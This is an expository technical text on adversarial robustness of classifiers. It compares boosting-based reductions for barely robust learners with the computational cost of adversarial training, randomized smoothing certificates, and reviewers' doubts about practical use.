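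Suppose half of the examples are at −1 with label −1 and half are at 1 with label +1, and the adversary can shift an input by up to 0.9. The first call returns a classifier with a cut-off at 0.85. Its ordinary error is zero, but its robust risk is 50% because the adversary can move an input from 1 to 0.1. The larger set of the example at −1 runs from −2.8 to 0.8, so the classifier is stable there and β is 1/2. Its selective version predicts −1 below −0.05, predicts +1 from 1.75 upward and abstains in between. It classifies every perturbation of −1 correctly because they all lie between −1.9 and −0.1.

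Only examples at 1 remain for the second call, which may return a classifier that always outputs +1. The chain now outputs −1 below −0.05 and +1 everywhere else, so its robust risk is zero.

### Why 37 calls can be enough

Each classifier is stable on at least a fraction β of the examples that the earlier ones left over. After T rounds, the fraction left is at most (1 − β)^T. Blum and colleagues set

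T = ln(2/ε) / β,

which brings this fraction down to at most ε/2.

The other errors come from stable but wrong answers. If the ordinary error in each round is at most ε′, round t adds at most ε′(1 − β)^(t−1) to the robust risk, because it handles only the examples left over from earlier rounds. The sum over all rounds is at most ε′/β. Setting ε′ = βε/2 makes this bound ε/2, so the total robust risk is at most ε.

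For β = 0.1 and ε = 0.05, T is 36.9, so 37 calls are enough. The table uses ε = 0.05 throughout:

| Fraction β | Calls | Largest ordinary error allowed per call |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 8 | 1.25% |
| 0.1 | 37 | 0.25% |
| 0.01 | 369 | 0.025% |

|U| does not appear because the argument counts examples, and each example is either stable or left over, however many perturbations it has. The ordinary reduction has to correct errors one perturbation at a time. In the construction behind its lower bound, every classifier before the target is open to attack on every example, so β is 0 and the chain would never make progress.

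The algorithm draws more training examples than the number of calls might suggest, because later rounds discard most of the examples they draw. The theorem allows 4T/ε draws in total for each example in a single call, which is about 3 million draws when β = 0.1, ε = 0.05 and each call uses 1,000 examples. If each classifier is stable on exactly a tenth of what is left, the expected number is about 435,000.

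Most of these examples don't need correct labels if the base learner tolerates a small amount of label noise. Blum and colleagues first train one classifier on labelled data, use it to label the remaining examples, and then run the boosting algorithm on those labels. This adds only one call to the base learner and reduces the number of labelled examples to what that call needs, but the ordinary error allowed per call falls to βε/4.

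### The cost of certifying stability

The algorithm must check stability on the larger set to decide which examples to keep for training. For the small grey image with 3^784 perturbations, the larger set lets each pixel move by two steps instead of one, so it contains 5^784 images, or about 10^548. The algorithm cannot list them all, so it needs a certification method that uses the classifier's structure. For linear classifiers and perturbation sets that are balls, computing the distance to the decision boundary is enough.

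The chain also needs certification at test time, when each selective classifier has to check all possible originals of an input. By contrast, an ordinary majority vote evaluates its voters only at the input itself. In his thesis, Montasser argues that efficient certification seems necessary for any efficient robust learner, because without certification, a learner cannot compute its own robust loss.

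### Allowing more ordinary errors

The limit βε/2 on ordinary error becomes strict when ε is small. Blum and colleagues relax it by adding a second layer of boosting. Each chain only has to reach a robust risk of 1/3, which takes ln(6)/β calls and allows an ordinary error of β/6. The α-Boost algorithm then combines many such chains by majority vote.

For β = 0.1 and a target robust risk of 0.1%, the allowed ordinary error rises from 0.005% to 1.7%, but the number of calls rises too. With 100,000 training examples, a single chain would need about 76 calls, while α-Boost needs 554 chains of 18 calls each, or about 10,000 calls, even if every chain succeeds at the first attempt.

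α-Boost now reweights whole examples instead of individual perturbations, because each chain is right at every perturbation of at least two thirds of the weighted examples. The number of rounds is 1 + 48 ln m, which does not depend on |U|.

It remains open whether the allowed ordinary error must shrink with β. If that error exceeded β, every stable answer could be wrong, and the chain would keep those errors.

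### Why the larger set is necessary

If a learner's robust risk is below 1/2 by a fixed margin on every reweighting of the examples, robustness to U itself is enough, because α-Boost can combine its classifiers directly. Blum and colleagues show that robustness to U can be useless under a weaker guarantee. Their construction has infinitely many columns, each with a top input labelled +1, a bottom input labelled −1 and a middle input. The adversary can move a top or bottom input to the middle. Every classifier in the class labels the top and bottom inputs correctly, and the class contains every possible labelling of the middle inputs.

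In the realizable case, each column contributes only its top or only its bottom input to the data, whichever matches the correct label of its middle input. A learner that ignores the data and labels each middle input by a coin flip makes no ordinary errors and is robust on half of the examples on average.

No learner can reliably predict the middle labels of columns it has not seen. Suppose the data are spread evenly over 100,000 columns and the correct middle labels are random. After 1,000 training examples, at least 99,000 columns are unseen, and any prediction for their middle inputs is right only half the time. The expected robust risk is therefore at least 49.5%. For any fixed number of training examples, this lower bound approaches 50% as the number of columns grows, so boosting cannot help, even though |U| is only 3 in this construction.

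The proof has a small gap, because the definition requires robustness on a fraction β of the data with high probability, while the coin-flipping learner achieves 1/2 only on average. If all the data are in one column, for example, its classifier is robust on all of the data or none of it. The gap is easy to repair for any β below 1/2 if the learner gives the correct middle label in every column it has seen. With enough examples, the unseen columns are probably all rare, so the coin flips are correct on close to half of the unseen columns' total weight.

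Requiring stability on the larger set rules out this learner. The top and bottom inputs of a column share a perturbation, so each is in the other's larger set. The coin-flipping classifier gives them different labels and is therefore not stable at either one.

Blum and colleagues also prove a converse, showing that their condition is not too strong. Any learner that achieves robust risk ε < 1/4 against U can be turned into a barely robust one with β = (1 − ε)/2 and ordinary error at most 2ε. The conversion takes the examples on which the robust learner's classifier is robust and finds the label it gives to most of them. The new classifier gives that label on the larger sets of the examples with that label, and the opposite label everywhere else.

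In the example with inputs at −1 and 1, the cut-off at 0 is perfectly robust to shifts of 0.9. Choosing the label −1 gives a classifier that outputs −1 from −2.8 to 0.8, so it is stable at −1 but not at 1. Because the larger sets of the two points overlap, a classifier stable at both would have to give them the same label, and so could not be accurate. This is why the converse's guarantee covers only about half of the examples.

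For balls, the larger set is a ball of twice the radius, but for other perturbation sets it can be much larger. The construction in Montasser's lower bound on oracle calls is an example, at least if size means the number of inputs, although he writes that he knows of no such case. In that construction, every set of u points from a pool of u^10 is the perturbation set of two inputs. Even for u = 2, when each input has two perturbations, the larger set contains 4,090 inputs.

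### A small experiment

Montasser's thesis tests the algorithm with a linear support vector machine (SVM), a standard method for finding linear classifiers, as the base learner. One dataset consists of synthetic points in two interleaving half-moons. The other is MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, with the task of telling odd digits from even ones. The adversary can move an input by a fixed Euclidean distance, which Montasser chose to be smaller than the distance between any two examples with different labels. In all three tests, the chain had two rounds:

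| Data and radius | Robust accuracy, one SVM | Robust accuracy, chain |
|---|---|---|
| Half-moons, 0.1 | 84.78% | 89.86% |
| MNIST, 0.5 | 73.9% | 80.05% |
| MNIST, 1.0 | 48.1% | 70.12% |

The gain is largest at radius 1.0, where a single SVM is robust on fewer than half of the examples. But the only baseline is a single linear classifier, and linear classifiers are unusually easy to certify. For neural networks, Montasser suggests training each network to be robust at twice the target radius and then retraining on the examples where it fails. The guarantee requires progress on these harder examples in every round, and he leaves open whether existing training methods would achieve it.

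## What the results say about the cost of adversarial training

Practitioners who want a robust neural network usually use adversarial training rather than a reduction to a standard learner. Adversarial training is a single training run in which every step searches for a harmful perturbation of each example and then trains the network on it. This search adds computation to every step, whereas a reduction requires more training runs.

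### An attack inside every training step

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write the goal as a minimum over a maximum:

min over θ of E [ max over z in U(x) of L(θ, z, y) ].

Here θ stands for the network's weights, E for the average over random examples (x, y), and L for the loss, which is large when the network gives the correct label a low probability. If L were 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, the quantity to minimise would be the robust risk.

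For the inner maximum, they use projected gradient descent (PGD). One training step works as follows:

1. Start from a random perturbation of the example.
2. Compute how the loss changes with each pixel value, and move every value by a fixed amount in the direction that raises the loss.
3. Pull back any value that has left the allowed range. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there have been K moves.
4. Update the weights to reduce the loss at the final perturbation.

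A linear classifier shows why gradients are so useful here. Suppose an image has two pixels with values a and b, the classifier outputs +1 when 2a − b is positive, and the adversary can change each value by up to 8 levels. For an example with label +1, the gradient of the loss points towards a lower a and a higher b. Moving both by 8 in those directions lowers the score 2a − b by 24, the most that any of the 17 × 17 = 289 perturbations can, so one gradient replaces a search through all of them. Networks are not linear, so PGD takes several smaller steps and may still miss the worst perturbation.

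Each gradient takes one forward and one backward pass through the network. An ordinary training step requires one gradient, and a step with a K-move attack requires K + 1. Mądry and colleagues used 7 moves on CIFAR-10 and 40 on MNIST, so each training step required 8 gradients on CIFAR-10 and 41 on MNIST.

Adversarial training may also require a larger network. When Mądry and colleagues trained their smallest MNIST networks against PGD, the networks gave every image the same label, although ordinary training worked on the same networks. On CIFAR-10 they made the layers ten times wider, so each pass took more computation.

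### What the attack adds to a training run

Shafahi, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Training for Free!*, compared training times on CIFAR-10, with an adversary that can move each pixel value by up to 8 of the 255 levels:

| Training | Minutes | Accuracy on unaltered images | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 780 | 95.0% | 0.0% |
| 7-move PGD | 5,418 | 87.3% | 45.5% |
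| "Free", 8 repeats | 785 | 86.0% | 46.3% |

PGD training took about 7 times as long as standard training, slightly less than the factor of 8 expected from the number of passes. The attack in the last column takes 20 steps from each of 10 random starts.

The "free" method gets two gradients from each backward pass, one for the weights and one for the pixels. It trains on the same batch 8 times in a row, and each pass updates the weights and moves the perturbation once. To keep the total number of passes the same as in standard training, it goes through the dataset an eighth as often. The attack therefore adds almost no computation, but the network gets fewer fresh batches.

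Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, went back to an attack with a single move, which researchers had dismissed as too weak. They found that it works if it starts from a random perturbation instead of the original image. They also used a faster learning-rate schedule and lower-precision arithmetic, and measured the time each method needed to reach 45% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10:

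| Method | Seconds per epoch | Epochs | Total minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7-move PGD | 104.9 | 10 | 17.5 |
| "Free", 8 repeats | 13.1 | 80 | 17.4 |
| One move, random start | 25.4 | 15 | 6.3 |

An epoch is one pass through the dataset, with each repeat in the "free" method counted separately. A "free" epoch takes as many gradient passes as a standard epoch, so we can use it as the unit. An epoch with 7 moves takes 8.0 units and an epoch with one move takes 1.9, almost exactly K + 1 for K moves.

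The original PGD code took 4,966 minutes on the same hardware, 783 times as long as the fast method. Changes to the schedule, arithmetic and network account for a factor of 284 in that gap, and the faster attack for only 2.8. Standard training benefits from the same changes, so an epoch of the fast method still takes about as long as two standard epochs, as Wong and colleagues acknowledge.

Training with the stronger attack still gives higher accuracy. In a longer run with the same improvements, 7-move PGD reached 50.7% in 69 minutes, while the best one-move variant reached 46.1% in 12 minutes. On ImageNet, the fast and "free" methods both reached 43% against changes of up to 2 levels, but the fast method took 12 hours and the "free" one took 52.

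One-move training can fail completely. Robust accuracy fell to 0.00% when the training attack started from the original image or moved 16 levels instead of 10. Wong and colleagues call this failure catastrophic overfitting. The network learns to resist the one-move attack used in training, but PGD still fools it on every image, including the training images.

### Cost and robust accuracy in 2026

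Catastrophic overfitting has remained a concern. *SORA* (2026) includes plain one-move training as a baseline to test whether newer methods avoid it.

Recent comparisons mostly use AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks that is harder to resist than PGD alone. In *FastAT Benchmark* (2026), an efficient variant of one-move training reaches 48.6% on CIFAR-10 in about 30 minutes and 26.2% on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, in about 31. More computation doesn't always help. Another method in the same benchmark takes ten hours on Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, and reaches only 17.9%.

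Another way to save time is to train adversarially on only some of the examples. *Augmentation-Guided Adversarial Training via Local Stability-Based Sample Selection* (2026) reports that selecting 20% of the examples cuts training time from 36.6 to 16.0 minutes on CIFAR-100 and from 230 to 114 minutes on Tiny-ImageNet, with higher robust accuracy than full PGD training.

*Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions* (2026) replaces the sequential moves with a single gradient computation over a more compute-intensive forward pass. This takes less compute than PGD training with three or more moves, but the experiments cover only MNIST.

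These methods aim for speed, while *VanillaBench* (2026) covers the most robust models. The CIFAR-10 models it compares have robust accuracies of 27% to 64% at 8 levels. On ImageNet, one large model has a robust accuracy of 62.1% at 4 levels and an accuracy of 78.8% on unaltered images. Wong and colleagues reached about 30% robust accuracy at 4 levels in 2020, though with a much smaller network and a weaker test. The robust models are still substantially less accurate on unaltered images than standard models of the same architecture.

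Extra computation may not close the remaining gap. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) fitted curves of robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 against computing power, and the curves level off near 90%. In a small study, people also scored about 90% on the attacked images, because roughly a tenth of the images no longer matched their original label. The images are small enough that changing each pixel value by up to 8 levels can sometimes change what they show.

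### The bounds for a CIFAR-10 image

The boosting bounds count calls to the standard learner, and each call is a full training run. Adversarial training with 7 attack steps per update takes about as much computation as 8 standard training runs, regardless of the number of possible perturbations.

To see how far apart the two are, take a CIFAR-10 image with 32 × 32 pixels and three colour channels, or 3,072 values. If each can move by up to 8 levels in either direction, it has 17 possible values, so |U| is about 17^3072, or 10^3780. The theory covers two labels, so suppose that the task is to tell animals from vehicles. With 50,000 training images, the natural logarithm of the size of the inflated dataset is

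ln 50,000 + 3,072 × ln 17 = 10.8 + 8,703.6 = 8,714.4.

Multiplying by 112 gives about 976,000 rounds for one run of ZeroRobustLoss, and each round calls the base learner at least once. The run would take more than 1,400 years at 780 minutes per call, and almost four years even at two minutes per call. The second boosting loop of the 2020 reduction would raise the total to nearly a trillion rounds if each inner run used 100 images.

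The lower-bound formula from the same paper gives far fewer calls. At error 1/3 it is

3,072 × ln 17 / ln 6 ≈ 4,857.6,

or at least 4,858 calls. More accurate base learners reduce both figures, as they did in the smaller example. The middle column uses the guarantee for AdaBoost:

| Error per call | Rounds that suffice for AdaBoost | Lower-bound formula |
|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 148,000 | 4,858 |
| 5% | 10,500 | 2,360 |
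| 1% | 5,400 | 1,643 |

To qualify for the last row, a learner needs 1% error on every reweighted dataset as well as on ordinary images.

### Why neither number predicts practice

The upper bound holds even for the least helpful PAC learner, and it treats every perturbation as a separate point to classify correctly. A real network usually gives similar answers on similar images, so a vote that is correct at one perturbation is likely to be correct at many nearby ones.

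The bound also depends on the precision of the pixel values, which hardly affects the difficulty of the task or how the pictures and attacks look. With 16 bits per pixel value instead of 8, the allowed range would contain 4,113 values instead of 17, and the bound would rise from 976,000 to about 2.9 million rounds. With real-valued pixels, the bound would be infinite.

Changing the strength of the adversary has a surprisingly small effect on the formula:

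| Largest change per pixel value | Rounds by the formula |
|---|---|
| 1 level | 379,000 |
| 8 levels | 976,000 |
| 128 levels | 1.9 million |

If the adversary can change each pixel by up to 128 levels, it can turn every image into the same uniform grey, so no classifier can be robust and the guarantee no longer applies. The formula still gives only five times as many rounds as for an invisible change of one level, because it depends on the number of possible perturbations rather than on how much they can disguise an image.

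The theorem behind the 4,858 calls doesn't apply to these images because, as with the small grey images, there are too few possible inputs. With 3,072 values of 8 bits each, there are 2^24,576 possible images, which is enough only for perturbation sets of up to 298 members. At that size, the formula gives 4 calls at error 1/3.

The lower bound also applies only to generic wrappers, not to methods that use gradients. A gradient with respect to the pixels is information about the inside of the classifier, which a reduction does not use if it only submits datasets to a learning algorithm. (A reduction does receive the finished classifiers and could use their gradients to attack them, but the classifiers in the proof are arbitrary functions, whose gradients would provide no information.) Because adversarial training has no guarantee of success, the small amount of computation it needs does not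 show that a reduction with a guarantee could need equally little.

### Adversarial training as an approximate oracle

Adversarial training resembles two of the oracles in the theory. Montasser describes it as a heuristic for robust ERM, and in the 2020 paper Montasser and colleagues fit it into their model with a mistake oracle.

PGD is an imperfect mistake oracle because it can miss a perturbation that fools the network. Any mistake it does find is real, so accuracy under attack is an upper limit on true robust accuracy. For example, the same CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues had an accuracy of 56.1% against a one-step attack, 50.0% against 7 steps and 45.8% against 20.

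There is some evidence that PGD comes close to finding the worst perturbation. Mądry and colleagues started it from 100,000 random points around each of several images, and the final losses were close together, with no extreme outliers. They point out that isolated, much worse perturbations could still exist. Wong and colleagues compared PGD with exact verification on two small MNIST networks, allowing changes of up to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. The networks had accuracies of 97.7% and 97.5% under PGD, and verification showed that their true accuracies were at least 96.7% and 96.8%. Verification was too slow for the same networks at 0.3, and for networks trained on larger images.

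The learner also does not meet the theory's requirements, because the algorithm with a mistake oracle needs an online learner with a mistake bound, and gradient descent on a deep network has no such bound in general. Fifteen epochs on 50,000 images involve 750,000 attacks, but the theorem does not guarantee that the network is robust after that many.

If a true robust ERM were available, the extra cost of robustness in the realizable case would not have to be extra data. By the bagging theorem, the number of examples grows only linearly with d, as in ordinary learning. For linear classifiers through the origin on 3,072 pixel values, d is 3,072 and d* is at most that. With every hidden constant set to 1, bagging needs about 31,000 examples for a robust risk of 10%, fewer than CIFAR-10 contains. For the two boosting loops of 2020, the number of stored examples alone would be about 1.9 trillion.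 (Linear classifiers are far too simple for these photographs, so this compares the guarantees and doesn't predict anyone's accuracy.)

Networks trained adversarially often do well on the training images and much worse on new ones. Montasser cites 2018 experiments by Ludwig Schmidt and co-workers that showed this, and notes that a single robust ERM can provably fail in a similar way. The similarity suggests, but doesn't establish, that real networks overfit for the same reason.

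A possible remedy, based on bagging, is to run adversarial training on several bootstrap samples and take a vote among the resulting networks. Each run would take K + 1 times as much computation as a standard run. However, the theorem assumes that each voter correctly classifies every perturbation of its own training examples. A network may not meet this condition even if PGD finds no perturbation that it misclassifies. The number of voters in the guarantee also grows with d*, which could be very large for a deep network.

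### Smoothing, a wrapper that comes with certificates

Randomized smoothing is closer to a wrapper than adversarial training is. It leaves the classifier unchanged, runs it on many copies of the input with random noise added, and returns the most common label. According to Shafahi and colleagues, Mathias Lecuyer and co-workers proposed it as a defence in 2018. In 2019 Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter proved a tight guarantee for Gaussian noise.

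Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise, and let p be the probability that the classifier gives a noisy copy of the input its most common label. If p is above 1/2, the smoothed label cannot change within a Euclidean distance of

r = σ Φ⁻¹(p),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. The worst case is a classifier whose boundary is flat. Noise crosses a flat boundary with probability 1 − p exactly when the boundary is at distance r, and moving the input by r brings it to the boundary, where the vote is tied. For example, if σ is 0.5 and 99% of noisy copies get the same label, r is about 1.16.

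The distance r is a certificate because it covers every attack within that distance, including ones not yet invented. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that get the correct label and a large enough r. Shafahi and colleagues report that Cohen and colleagues' method reached 12% on ImageNet at a distance of 3, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. They consider that distance roughly equivalent to changing every pixel value by 2 levels, and adversarially trained networks kept about 43% accuracy under attacks of that size. The 12% is guaranteed, up to a small probability of sampling error, whereas a better attack could lower the 43%. The guarantee also covers large changes to a few pixels, which the 2-level limit does not allow.

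The certificate is hard to obtain when every pixel can change. On CIFAR-10, changing all 3,072 values by 8 levels moves an image by √3072 × 8/255, or about 1.74. With noise of standard deviation σ = 0.5, or about 127 levels, at least 99.97% of the noisy copies must get the same label to certify this distance. The classifier therefore has to recognise images under noise far larger than the 8-level attack.

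An ordinary classifier usually cannot do this. Denoised smoothing, introduced by Hadi Salman and co-workers in 2020, puts a denoiser in front of a pretrained classifier so that the classifier receives images close to those it was trained on. The method doesn't require retraining the classifier or access to its internals, but it does require training the denoiser.

Low ordinary error does not guarantee low robust risk under either form of smoothing. Suppose half of the examples are positive, and a classifier answers +1 only in a tiny region around each positive example and −1 everywhere else. It makes no ordinary errors. But almost every noisy copy of an example falls outside these regions, so the smoothed classifier answers −1 everywhere. Its answers have large certified distances but are wrong on every positive example, so its robust risk is 50%. A denoiser would help only if it moved the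 noisy copies back into the right regions, and the classifier's accuracy does not guarantee that it will.

Smoothing also moves computation from training to use. Certifying the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10 with 100,000 noisy copies each takes a billion forward passes, while 205 epochs of standard training take about 10 million forward and backward passes. Even if all 100,000 copies of an image get the same label, the user can conclude with 99.9% confidence only that p is above 0.99993, which limits the certified distance to 3.8σ.

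### The reviewers' doubts about practical use

Reviewers had already raised the gap between theory and practice when they assessed the 2020 paper by Montasser and colleagues for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. One objected that inflating the dataset is impractical for the perturbation sets that researchers study most, such as small changes to every pixel. A second called the result "way far from being computationally relevant", but blamed the difficulty of the problem and not the paper. A third thought the need for finite perturbation sets might mean that the paper addressed the wrong version of the question, or that black-box robustification was too much to hope for in practice.

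Montasser and colleagues answered these doubts partly by pointing to their results for a mistake oracle, which work for infinite perturbation sets and never inflate the dataset. This answers the first objection well, since attacks like PGD exist for such sets. It only partly answers the third, because the guarantee then depends on an online learner with a finite mistake bound, which a fourth reviewer considered a strong assumption. When the first reviewer asked for a concrete example, Montasser and colleagues added the OR functions, a much simpler class than any that practitioners use for images.

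The fourth reviewer also worried about the dual VC dimension, which can be exponential in the number of a model's parameters. Montasser and colleagues replied that for many natural classes it is at most polynomial in the VC dimension. In the published bounds, the dual VC dimension affects the number of calls only through a logarithm, but it strongly affects the number of training examples. For a network with millions of parameters, even a polynomial bound would require far more images than anyone has.

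The same reviewer first criticised the restriction to the realizable case, but agreed after the rebuttal that it is not a strong assumption for deep networks. This is formally reasonable, because a large enough network can fit any training set in which no two differently labelled images can be perturbed into the same image. But if a tenth of attacked CIFAR-10 images no longer fit their labels, as the 2024 study found, a perfectly robust network would have to give those images labels that people consider wrong.

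The meta-review recommended the paper by Montasser and colleagues for its theoretical importance but noted that the reduction may not be efficient. Montasser and colleagues themselves describe their results as still mostly theoretical in the published paper. The third reviewer thought it might be more interesting to start from learners that are already weakly robust. The paper had left that question open, and the later work on barely robust learners took it up.
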